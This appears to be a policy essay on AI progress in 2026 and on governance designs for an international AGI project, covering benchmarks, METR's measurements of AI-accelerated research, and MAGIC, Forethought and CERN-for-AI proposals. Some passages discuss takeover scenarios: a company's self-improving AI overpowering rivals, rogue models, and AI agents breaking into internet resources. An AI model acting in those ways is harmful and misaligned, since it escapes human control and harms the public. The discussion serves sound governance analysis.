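$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}, \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = e^{a(C-D)}$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If $C$ rises by the same amount every month, the odds of success, $p/(1-p)$, multiply by the same factor every month. The score itself stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this pattern if each score stands for a chance of success.

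| 2026 | Best score | Odds of success | Monthly growth in odds since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | 0.005 | |
| July | 30.2% | 0.43 | about 3-fold |
| September | 62.7% | 1.68 | about 2.7-fold |

Three results from two companies are weak evidence for a trend, and at scores near zero a few lucky successes change the odds a lot. Scores also depend on the harness. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it also scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. That raised the odds almost 600-fold, as much as they would rise in nearly six months if they tripled each month.

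An aggregate hides such leaps because they happen at different times. If one of 36 equally weighted tests jumps by 60 points, the average rises by less than 2. Astra's gains were uneven. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6 percent on a test of computer use, up from 65.7 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, found that Astra's hallucination rate, or how often a model invents an answer, fell from 92 to 51 percent. A smooth index is also little help in predicting when a particular skill will improve. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who followed speech recognition scores in 2013 could not have known that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

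### Why METR's task horizons are hard to read

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares different tasks by how long skilled people take to do them. It fits a curve to a model's successes and failures to find the task length that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) estimated that this "time horizon" had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

The estimates for the best models have since become too uncertain to show whether the trend has continued. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes these values from METR's data.

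| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours | 70 minutes |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 15 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. When a model completes almost every task in the set, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached at least that level. Longer tasks would help but take a lot of expert time to prepare. If five experts each attempted twenty 40-hour tasks, that would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of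 one person's work.

How sudden the last step in the table looks also depends on how much reliability the user needs. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled at 50 percent reliability but rose by only four minutes at 80 percent. Users could therefore hand over much longer tasks to Opus 4.6 only if they were willing to check and repeat the work.

METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity can delay its measurements or lead it to skip a release. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The record of AI progress may therefore become less reliable when a break in the trend would matter most.

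### Restricted releases

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. It later turned this into a permanent arrangement with two versions, which share the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

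OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for a shorter time. It began the rollout on 3 September with selected customers and planned to open the model to paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. At first, outsiders had little more than examples to judge the model by, and Techzine said it would have to wait for broader availability to see how people received it.

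By November, OpenAI was releasing models with the same rating much more widely. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol to paying users and developers on the same day. Both are rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), which adds that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. In September, one flagship model had this rating. Ten weeks later, it also applied to Sol, a model for everyday work priced at $2 per million input tokens.

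In some ways these releases are still gradual. The new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than the old one on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Robert Trager said iterative deployment needs small, frequent steps. But ordinary users can study only the filtered version. If Fable refuses to help with a cyberattack, they learn that its filter worked but very little about what Mythos could do. Vetted security firms can find out more, but they will not use the model as a criminal would.

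A restricted model can still affect people who never use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared, which it treats as a sign that AI was finding flaws at scale. Attackers and defenders can both use a disclosed flaw, so people without access to the model had to install patches faster. Giving vetted users early access probably helped defenders, but it also let a few organisations learn about the risks before anyone else could.

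### How far ahead the internal models are

Developers do not routinely publish the date their staff start using a model, so nobody can directly measure the lag between internal use and release. The available dates give only rough limits. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it was already restricting internal work with the model. It began releasing Astra 27 days later, so staff had the model for at least that long before release.

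For Anthropic, the best evidence comes from METR, which examined the company's internal records between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. If the July model was still unreleased when METR published its report on 5 November, it had been finished for more than three months. METR also lists a 2022 model that Anthropic never released, so keeping models back is not new for the company.

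The gap in ability may be smaller. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user noticed that two of the internal models share dates with public ones and took them to be versions of the same pretrained models. The internal versions score only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than the public ones on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year, that is three weeks of progress. This is one forum user's reading of a chart, but it shows why an internal model's age is a poor guide to how far ahead it is.

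As progress speeds up, the same delay creates a bigger gap. At Anthropic's earlier pace, a three-month delay created a gap of about 4 points, and it now creates one of about 7. Companies can also use their models much more heavily than customers can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough figure of 10,000 times more computing power.

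Whether progress looks continuous can depend on which models are in the data. According to Mowshowitz, someone who saw only the public models could argue that ability had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise grown at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out, because they show a steeper slope. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well. With so few data points, a jump and an acceleration are hard to tell apart, and the public did not have the most informative points until November.

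### Firms and jobs

Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than its test scores have risen. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that rate, it would take almost five more years for half of firms to use AI. The survey counts a firm with one occasional user the same as a firm that has reorganised around AI, so it can miss growth in AI use within firms.

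The effects on employment are also limited so far. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no widespread displacement, although employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Even in programming, where AI is strong, much of the extra activity does not reach customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent.

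Spending on AI is growing much faster. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But he points out that OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose one company has revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has revenue of 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

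### AI's contribution to AI research

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from AI companies. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

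| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models doing the rating |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | Anthropic |
| Productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times | Anthropic staff, in informal polls |
| GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to speed up AI development | "High", a first for a public OpenAI model | OpenAI |
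| Growth in Anthropic's capability scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, using Anthropic's index and data |

Anthropic says that the code figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey as evidence about automated research in a February risk report. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

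Anthropic has promised extra precautions if AI makes the company's progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In its August risk report, the company said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

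METR's fuller study put the pace in October at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, mostly working as an assistant to human researchers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

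Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Those are real drawbacks of openness, but the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement about the most important claim.

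Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that doubling overall progress requires a much larger gain for researchers. Capability depends on both software and training compute. If each normally supplies half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research needs both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of experiments is fixed, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. She settles on about 10 times, partly because ideas get harder to find, and notes that this is close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement is mildly reassuring, though METR considers the staff polls very weak evidence.

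A twofold speed-up does not mean that progress has become self-sustaining. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would raise capability at a rate $b$, and that each unit of progress produces a further $f$ units by making research more productive. Total growth then settles at

$$g = b + fg, \qquad g = \frac{b}{1-f}$$

so progress doubles when $f$ is 0.5, and runs away only when $f$ reaches 1. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of a 9 percent gain in research productivity per capability point, against the 15 percent needed for a runaway, gives an $f$ of about 0.6 and growth 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback. METR's finding is therefore compatible with feedback too weak to run by itself. But if the gain per point rose from 9 to 12 percent, $f$ would be 0.8 and growth would eventually be five times as fast, still without crossing the threshold.

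Chan and colleagues published their paper in September, before METR's results came out. Its authors include Anthropic's Jack Clark and OpenAI's Pachocki, so people at rival companies share the concern about automated research. Exame reported that some of the paper's tentative extrapolations show AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's index, which Mowshowitz quotes, is faster, with near full automation plausible by the end of 2027. Both projections rely on the assumption that AI will master the hardest research tasks at about the same pace as the easier ones. METR's finding that AI still works mainly as an assistant doesn't settle whether it will.

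### How the predictions have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to spread slowly and a declaration of AGI to change little. The Census and employment figures are consistent with this so far, and none of these measures shows an obvious break after Brockman's "AGI era" declaration. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected computing costs and the need for real-world data to slow automated research. METR did not find a serious bottleneck, but this is only weak evidence against them because METR was unsure and looked just a year ahead.

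The public models fit well with OpenAI's belief in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI's inference that people can learn about each system before the next one arrives has held up less well, because Anthropic already had three newer models while outsiders were still studying their predecessors.

Nothing so far resembles Yudkowsky's takeoff in a week or one developer pulling away from all the others. In September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same overall score. But this year's evidence has favored people who expected AI research to accelerate itself. Mowshowitz puts the speed-up at Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, while Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up for 2026. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation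 leads to superintelligence within a year. There is much better evidence for the acceleration than for the compounding, which nobody outside the companies has yet been able to observe.

Supporters of capability thresholds were right that dangerous abilities would arrive at different times. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology and chemistry and in AI self-improvement. Supporters also hoped that specific thresholds would be easier to recognise than AGI, but Anthropic's research threshold has been disappointing in this respect. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above the twofold threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed it, while Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

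## A single international project in a field of many developers

Anthropic judges for itself whether its models have crossed the company's research threshold, because no outside body has the authority to decide. Advocates of a single international project would move the most advanced work out of companies and into an institution that several governments oversee. The idea grew out of the early argument that one project would decide everything, and its strictest versions would be a step towards Bostrom's singleton. But governments would now have to set up such an institution when companies already have the staff, chips and customers.

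Many people call a single international AI project a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund jointly. The label covers projects with different aims. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that had used it. Some were meant to create a public counterweight to commercial laboratories. Others were meant to set up an institute to test models, give Europe more computing power, or build the most advanced systems jointly. Only a few would require other developers to stop.

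### Four designs

The strictest proposal comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), in which MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from training runs above a set amount of computing power. MAGIC's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, redesign them until they could prove them safe, and only then build slightly stronger ones. If they could not find a proof, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. In *Taking control* (2023), a wider set of policies from the same month, a global cap on computing power would let MAGIC do this work without racing anyone.

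Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. The author expects many of the details to be wrong, but gives them so that others can criticise them. The coalition would try to secure at least a short monopoly on AGI without letting any one country control superintelligence. It would hire one or more existing companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.

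In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage describes a plan that begins with cooperation and consolidates later. A small but growing group of companies and countries would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable thieves, who could otherwise take whatever the partners achieved. The partners would next work out how to keep AI safe, then pool computing power and research secrets to take it far beyond human intelligence, and finally distribute the benefits. Brundage avoids the term AGI because he thinks progress is smoother than a "before" and "after" would suggest, so his project has no single moment at which it takes charge.

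The European plans are mainly about catching up. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues want Europe to spend €30–35 billion over three years on an institution for trustworthy AI that could also build frontier models. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* presents such an institution as an answer to a call by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen.

| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Staged CERN | European CERN |
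|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs, with the US and China as possible sponsors | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany; others may join | A few companies and countries at first, eventually all countries | EU states and like-minded partners |
| Control | Member states, with voting rules left open | Votes in proportion to investment; 52% for the US | Wider approval for bigger decisions, some perhaps by randomly chosen people | A public body whose researchers have wide autonomy |
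| Exclusive? | Yes, worldwide | Yes among members; others lose AI-related trade if they build frontier models | Not by law at first, but it aims for a clear lead | No |
| Security | An isolated, guarded facility | Encrypted parameters split among the founders; kill switches | The highest standard before partners pool their research | Europe's own computing infrastructure |
| Benefits | Scientific results first, then economic gains, shared among members | Profits in proportion to investment; 10% of equity for all countries that obey the limits | Access to the AI or its results for everyone | Shared among participating governments and businesses |

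Forethought's voting rules show how hard it is to give one country most of the votes and still restrain it. The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Releasing a model's parameters or changing the basic goals it follows would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. But companies may buy up to 23 percent of the equity, in non-voting shares. If they buy all 23 percent and those shares are excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent, enough to meet the two-thirds vote requirement alone. The founders' agreement would then be the only check, and the rule on major decisions in the note's draft treaty omits it.

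The physical safeguards look stronger. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches, and nobody could decrypt the model's parameters without the consent of six founders. These measures address the danger that the United States would take over the data centres once AGI existed. However, if a leader can use a kill switch alone, any one of nine governments could halt the project.

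The draft treaty also shares a problem that OpenAI and Microsoft had, because some of its terms depend on when AGI arrives. Members must replace this interim treaty within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. The 2045 deadline makes the vague trigger less dangerous, but members who gain from the interim terms would have a reason to deny for years that AGI had arrived.

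### Absorbing or stopping the other developers

In 2023, Hausenloy and his co-authors could describe the leading developers as a handful of companies based in the United States. Seven months later, sixteen companies from several continents signed the Seoul commitments. The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a company can be and still count as one. At least five of the six American companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 build leading models, and several Chinese companies publish open-weight models.

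A monopoly would have to absorb these developers or stop them. Buying them would be very expensive. Microsoft's stake put OpenAI's value at about $500 billion in October 2025, so the European plan's three-year budget would have bought less than a tenth of that one company. Forethought's coalition would save money by hiring developers instead of buying them, but the others would still have to give up frontier training.

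Brundage thinks companies might join voluntarily if they feared nationalisation or strict regulation, or wanted government help with security. OpenAI had envisaged something similar in its stop-and-assist promise. The companies would probably need an exemption from competition law. Brundage does not say how the partners would sell what they invented together, which investors would probably ask about first.

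To stop the other developers, governments need a limit that training runs may not exceed. MAGIC's limit is an amount of computing power, and Forethought suggests $10^{27}$ operations for members' own training runs. Above that, a member would need the project's approval and would have to let inspectors check that the new model could not automate much AI research. But a fixed limit would soon be too generous because algorithms are improving. If they become 2.5 to 10 times more efficient each year, as published estimates suggest, a run of $10^{26}$ operations will match today's run of $10^{27}$ within one to two and a half years. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore lower the limit over time. Each reduction would bring in smaller companies and perhaps universities, so a successful monopoly would have to police more and more developers.

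Hausenloy and colleagues expected cloud companies to enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' training runs. But Google also trains its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in OpenAI, so these companies would be policing themselves or their partners. Governments would also need a register of advanced chips and controls on the equipment that makes them.

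A monopoly is most feasible in chips. Brundage points out that manufacturers need a machine from a single Dutch company, ASML, to make the most advanced chips, whereas North Korea built nuclear weapons on a comparatively small budget. Forethought chose the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany as founders of its proposed project because of their place in the chip supply chain. It left out Taiwan, which is at least as important to that supply chain, to make China more likely to join.

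Inspectors would then have to check that everyone was complying. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, expect this to be feasible for superintelligence because the necessary data centres are too large to hide, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring built into chips could supply further evidence. They draw on research that found arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. They accept that AI in general meets neither condition, but think a superintelligence project would meet both.

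It is doubtful that inspectors could verify a ban on projects outside the international one if superintelligence comes from the same companies, chips and models as ordinary products. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre but would struggle to tell a forbidden project from work on an office assistant. The inspector might have to examine code and training data, which companies and governments would be reluctant to show to a rival's representatives.

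Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately set aside whether governments would ever agree to a moratorium. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national bans and turn them into a treaty. How countries establish an exclusive project affects how safe it is, although it is reasonable to describe the goal before working out how to reach it. A ban that leaves out one capable country halts development in the countries that were willing to stop and lets it continue in the one left out.

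### How long the project could stay ahead

Brundage and Forethought both want the project to have a large lead so that it can slow down when it needs to. Suppose a joint project includes every leading laboratory, and the best open-weight models outside it trail by about four months. The project then spends twelve months on safety before building anything stronger. If outsiders keep their usual pace, they catch up after four months and are eight months ahead when the project resumes.

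More generally, let $L$ be the lead in months, $P$ the length of the pause and $s$ the outsiders' speed as a fraction of their usual pace. They catch up after $L/s$ months, so the project keeps its lead throughout the pause only if

$$s < \frac{L}{P}$$

With a lead of four months and a pause of twelve, the limits on outsiders have to cut their speed by more than two-thirds.

| Outsiders' speed | They draw level after | Their position after 12 months |
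|---|---|---|
| Usual pace | 4 months | 8 months ahead |
| Half | 8 months | 2 months ahead |
| One-third | 12 months | Level |
| One-quarter | 16 months | 1 month behind |

Outsiders might slow down even without a ban, because some of them learn by copying the leaders. If half of their progress came from copying and the project published nothing, they would need eight months to catch up. But the project may not include every leading laboratory, and a company one month behind that refused to join would pass it after a month. If thieves copied the project's parameters, its lead over them would disappear at once, which is why all the plans for a monopoly emphasize security.

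Larger training runs could lengthen the lead. If effective compute outside the project grows tenfold a year, a run three times as large adds almost six months and one ten times as large adds twelve. Forethought's upper figure would therefore cover the whole year of safety work. But to gain that year, the project would first have to build a more powerful system than anyone else had planned, so the dangerous abilities would arrive sooner. The note accepts that this would speed up AI and would "gladly trade" an earlier AGI for more control over it. The trade is good only if the project stops when it should, and its members would be under pressure to use the result after paying for the largest training run in history.

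Joining in small steps creates a different problem, because the steps that are easiest for companies to take would do the least for safety. Brundage suggests that one company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 percent, so that nobody takes a big risk at any one step. If contributions kept tripling, they would go from 1 percent to 3, 9, 27 and 81. More than 90 percent of the computing power would remain outside the project until the fourth step, and the project could not slow the field down before then.

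A lead also helps only with some dangers. Brundage distinguishes relative capabilities, which matter when a defender needs to be ahead of an attacker, from absolute ones, where any system above a certain level is dangerous. A project with a long lead in cybersecurity could find and repair flaws before weaker systems exploited them. But if outsiders' models can already help someone make a new biological weapon, the project's better model offers much less protection, though it might help develop vaccines or detectors.

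### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence, and especially an American "Manhattan Project" for it, would be self-defeating on the racers' own assumptions. A country has reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. That would require a very rapid leap in military capability, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement. But if such a leap is coming, rivals have a reason to attack the project before it succeeds, the developers have the least time to learn to control the superintelligence, and the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions.

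*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose that each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These are the numbers in their example, but their printed table has the last two the wrong way round, which would make holding back the best choice in every case.) If $p$ is the chance that the rival holds back, a country should hold back when

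$$10p > 2p + (1-p), \qquad p > \tfrac{1}{9}$$

An 11 percent chance is enough, so inspections could be quite unreliable and still prevent a race. But if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, a country would race however much it trusted its rival. The argument therefore depends on leaders believing that they would lose almost as much by winning the race as by losing it. An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how easily leaders might not believe this. A government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, will go ahead. It will stop only if an agreement reduces the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

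Their argument also applies to a coalition that excludes a major power. The Chinese government may see a project in which the United States holds 52 percent of the votes as an American project with more money. Forethought's coalition would offer outsiders equity, cheap access and a promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Like Bostrom's agreement to share the gains, that promise would be hardest to enforce if the coalition gained a decisive advantage, which is also when the case for a monopoly is strongest.

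Concentrated power is a danger even if no foreign rival objects. Brundage proposes to address this by separating where the AI runs from who makes decisions about it. Electricity companies, for example, are often monopolies, but governments set their terms and require them to serve everyone. The comparison works only while the project is weaker than the governments that regulate it.

### Inspectors instead of a laboratory

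Some people who share the fear of catastrophe think a CERN for AI is a distraction. They argue that the versions that would help most, such as a pause followed by a merger of all the leading companies, are unrealistic. The realistic version, they expect, is a new European laboratory that would probably be several model generations behind the leading developers and do little to restrain them. They think the main things lacking are enforcement and political will, which more research will not supply. They want countries to agree on binding red lines now and then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects nuclear sites.

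They cite the ozone agreements as a precedent. Countries first agreed on a general convention and then on the Montreal Protocol, whose controls they tightened over time. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the same protocol in support of MAGIC, but it is a better precedent for the inspectorate, because governments phased out the harmful chemicals at many companies without having to give one laboratory the exclusive right to develop refrigerants.

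An inspectorate can work with five developers or fifty, and it can begin before anyone has built AGI. But it needs a limit to enforce and access to the companies' internal models. It would also be of limited use if nobody knew how to fix the problems inspectors found. The early stages of Brundage's plan address that lack of knowledge, and companies could carry them out without merging.

There are serious reasons to doubt that the European laboratory would catch up with the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* itself warns that a public project could lose the competition for talent and that Europe often delivers infrastructure late. Even if the laboratory fell behind, it could still train independent experts for an inspectorate to employ.

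### Preparing for a crisis

Forethought's note argues for preparing a detailed design for a joint project, even if governments don't want one today, so that it is ready if some event suddenly changes what politicians will accept. American leaders who think AI will matter about as much as electricity might join mainly to share the cost. If they came to expect an intelligence explosion, they would pay much more for control, and other countries would be more willing to threaten them. The Netherlands could withhold chipmaking equipment, for example, or several countries could close their markets to American AI. The author considers the electricity view more likely but thinks a project would have its best chance if leaders expected an intelligence explosion.

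A crisis would also leave little time. Seifert's *All sounds good except when you look* recounts that the original CERN began as a response to European physicists leaving for better-funded American laboratories. About three and a half years passed between the first public proposal, in December 1949, and the signing of the convention. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 64-fold if it doubled every seven months, and more than 1,000-fold if it doubled every four. A draft treaty could shorten the delay, but governments in a hurry might accept it without fixing faults such as the voting rule.

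Consolidation might also help by leaving fewer organisations to merge or inspect. Forethought's note projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, which perhaps only three organisations could afford. But the cost of matching a given model falls quickly. With tenfold efficiency gains each year, matching the trillion-dollar model would cost $100 billion after one year and $10 billion after two, even if chips became no cheaper. The project might therefore monopolise the newest abilities while older ones, possibly including dangerous ones, spread much as before.

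Sceptics often mention the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear energy under international control. Brundage thinks it is too early to say whether a joint AI project would fail in the same way. He notes that AI was developed in private companies instead of a military programme, and that its supply chain is more concentrated. The concentration should make control easier. Private development may make governments less possessive of the technology, but it also means that shareholders have to agree.

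### Keeping the existing companies

Bostrom's earlier work did much to inspire joint projects, but his *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes a model that needs no new laboratory. Companies would go on developing AI under government safety rules, while people and governments worldwide could buy shares in them. The host country would promise not to seize the companies. Foreign rivals would gain some profit and influence without having to build their own AGI, and powerful people everywhere would have a financial reason to respect the arrangement. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", or at least something the status quo partly resembles, so governments could begin at once.

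Bostrom argues that this is more inclusive than it sounds. A nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8 percent of the world's population who live elsewhere. He estimates that ownership of such a project would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of shares worldwide, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 is complete inequality. Both are extremely unequal, and wide ownership need not mean wide control. In one of his illustrations, some shares carry 1,000 votes and others carry one. If 1 percent of all shares were the first kind, their holders would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom says that voting rights should ideally be widely distributed too, but founders rarely agree to that voluntarily.

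The model has two versions. The version with several companies fits today's field, but no company can slow down for long without being overtaken, and Bostrom acknowledges that if one refuses to sell a harmful product, another may sell it. In the version with one company, the host government would help its favourite buy competitors and would hold back the rest. That could create a lead, but it would also bring back most of the problems of a monopoly. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. He doubts that ordinary regulation could keep up with a fast takeoff and suggests placing officials inside the companies or setting up a joint task force, so even this model may need the close supervision that advocates of a public project want.

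### Altman's endgames and the US–China dialogue

In October 2026, Sam Altman described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals*, which relays a report by The Information. In the first, an agency like the IAEA would set safety rules for every leading developer and audit models before release. In the second, which he called the "Demis plan" after Demis Hassabis's idea of a CERN for AI, the main laboratories would merge or channel their research through one consortium that supplied models to member countries. In the third, one company's self-improving AI would make that company powerful enough to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips its rivals depend on. Altman called this outcome "terrible" and named it after Yudkowsky, who now campaigns for an international ban.

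Altman reportedly favours an inspectorate over a merger. Hassabis's own proposal of July 2026, for a standards body that would test models before release, is also closer to an inspectorate. Altman reportedly told staff that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors. A company in that position can accept inspections if its rivals face them too, but it would find it much harder to be the first to hand over its research.

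The United States and China have so far agreed to a dialogue, which is more modest than an inspectorate. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China described it as a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a channel for communicating about incidents. The two governments can run such a channel without agreeing on what superintelligence is. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" on superintelligence but did not adopt the term, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

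The US and China have to settle what counts as an incident for their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such events, then agree on how serious an event must be before they warn each other. The News International reports that a White House task force has started work on reporting rules for breaches and rogue models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

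The experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is behind, he said, but near enough to believe it can catch up. That gives it a reason to refuse any agreement that would keep it behind, including a joint project under American control.

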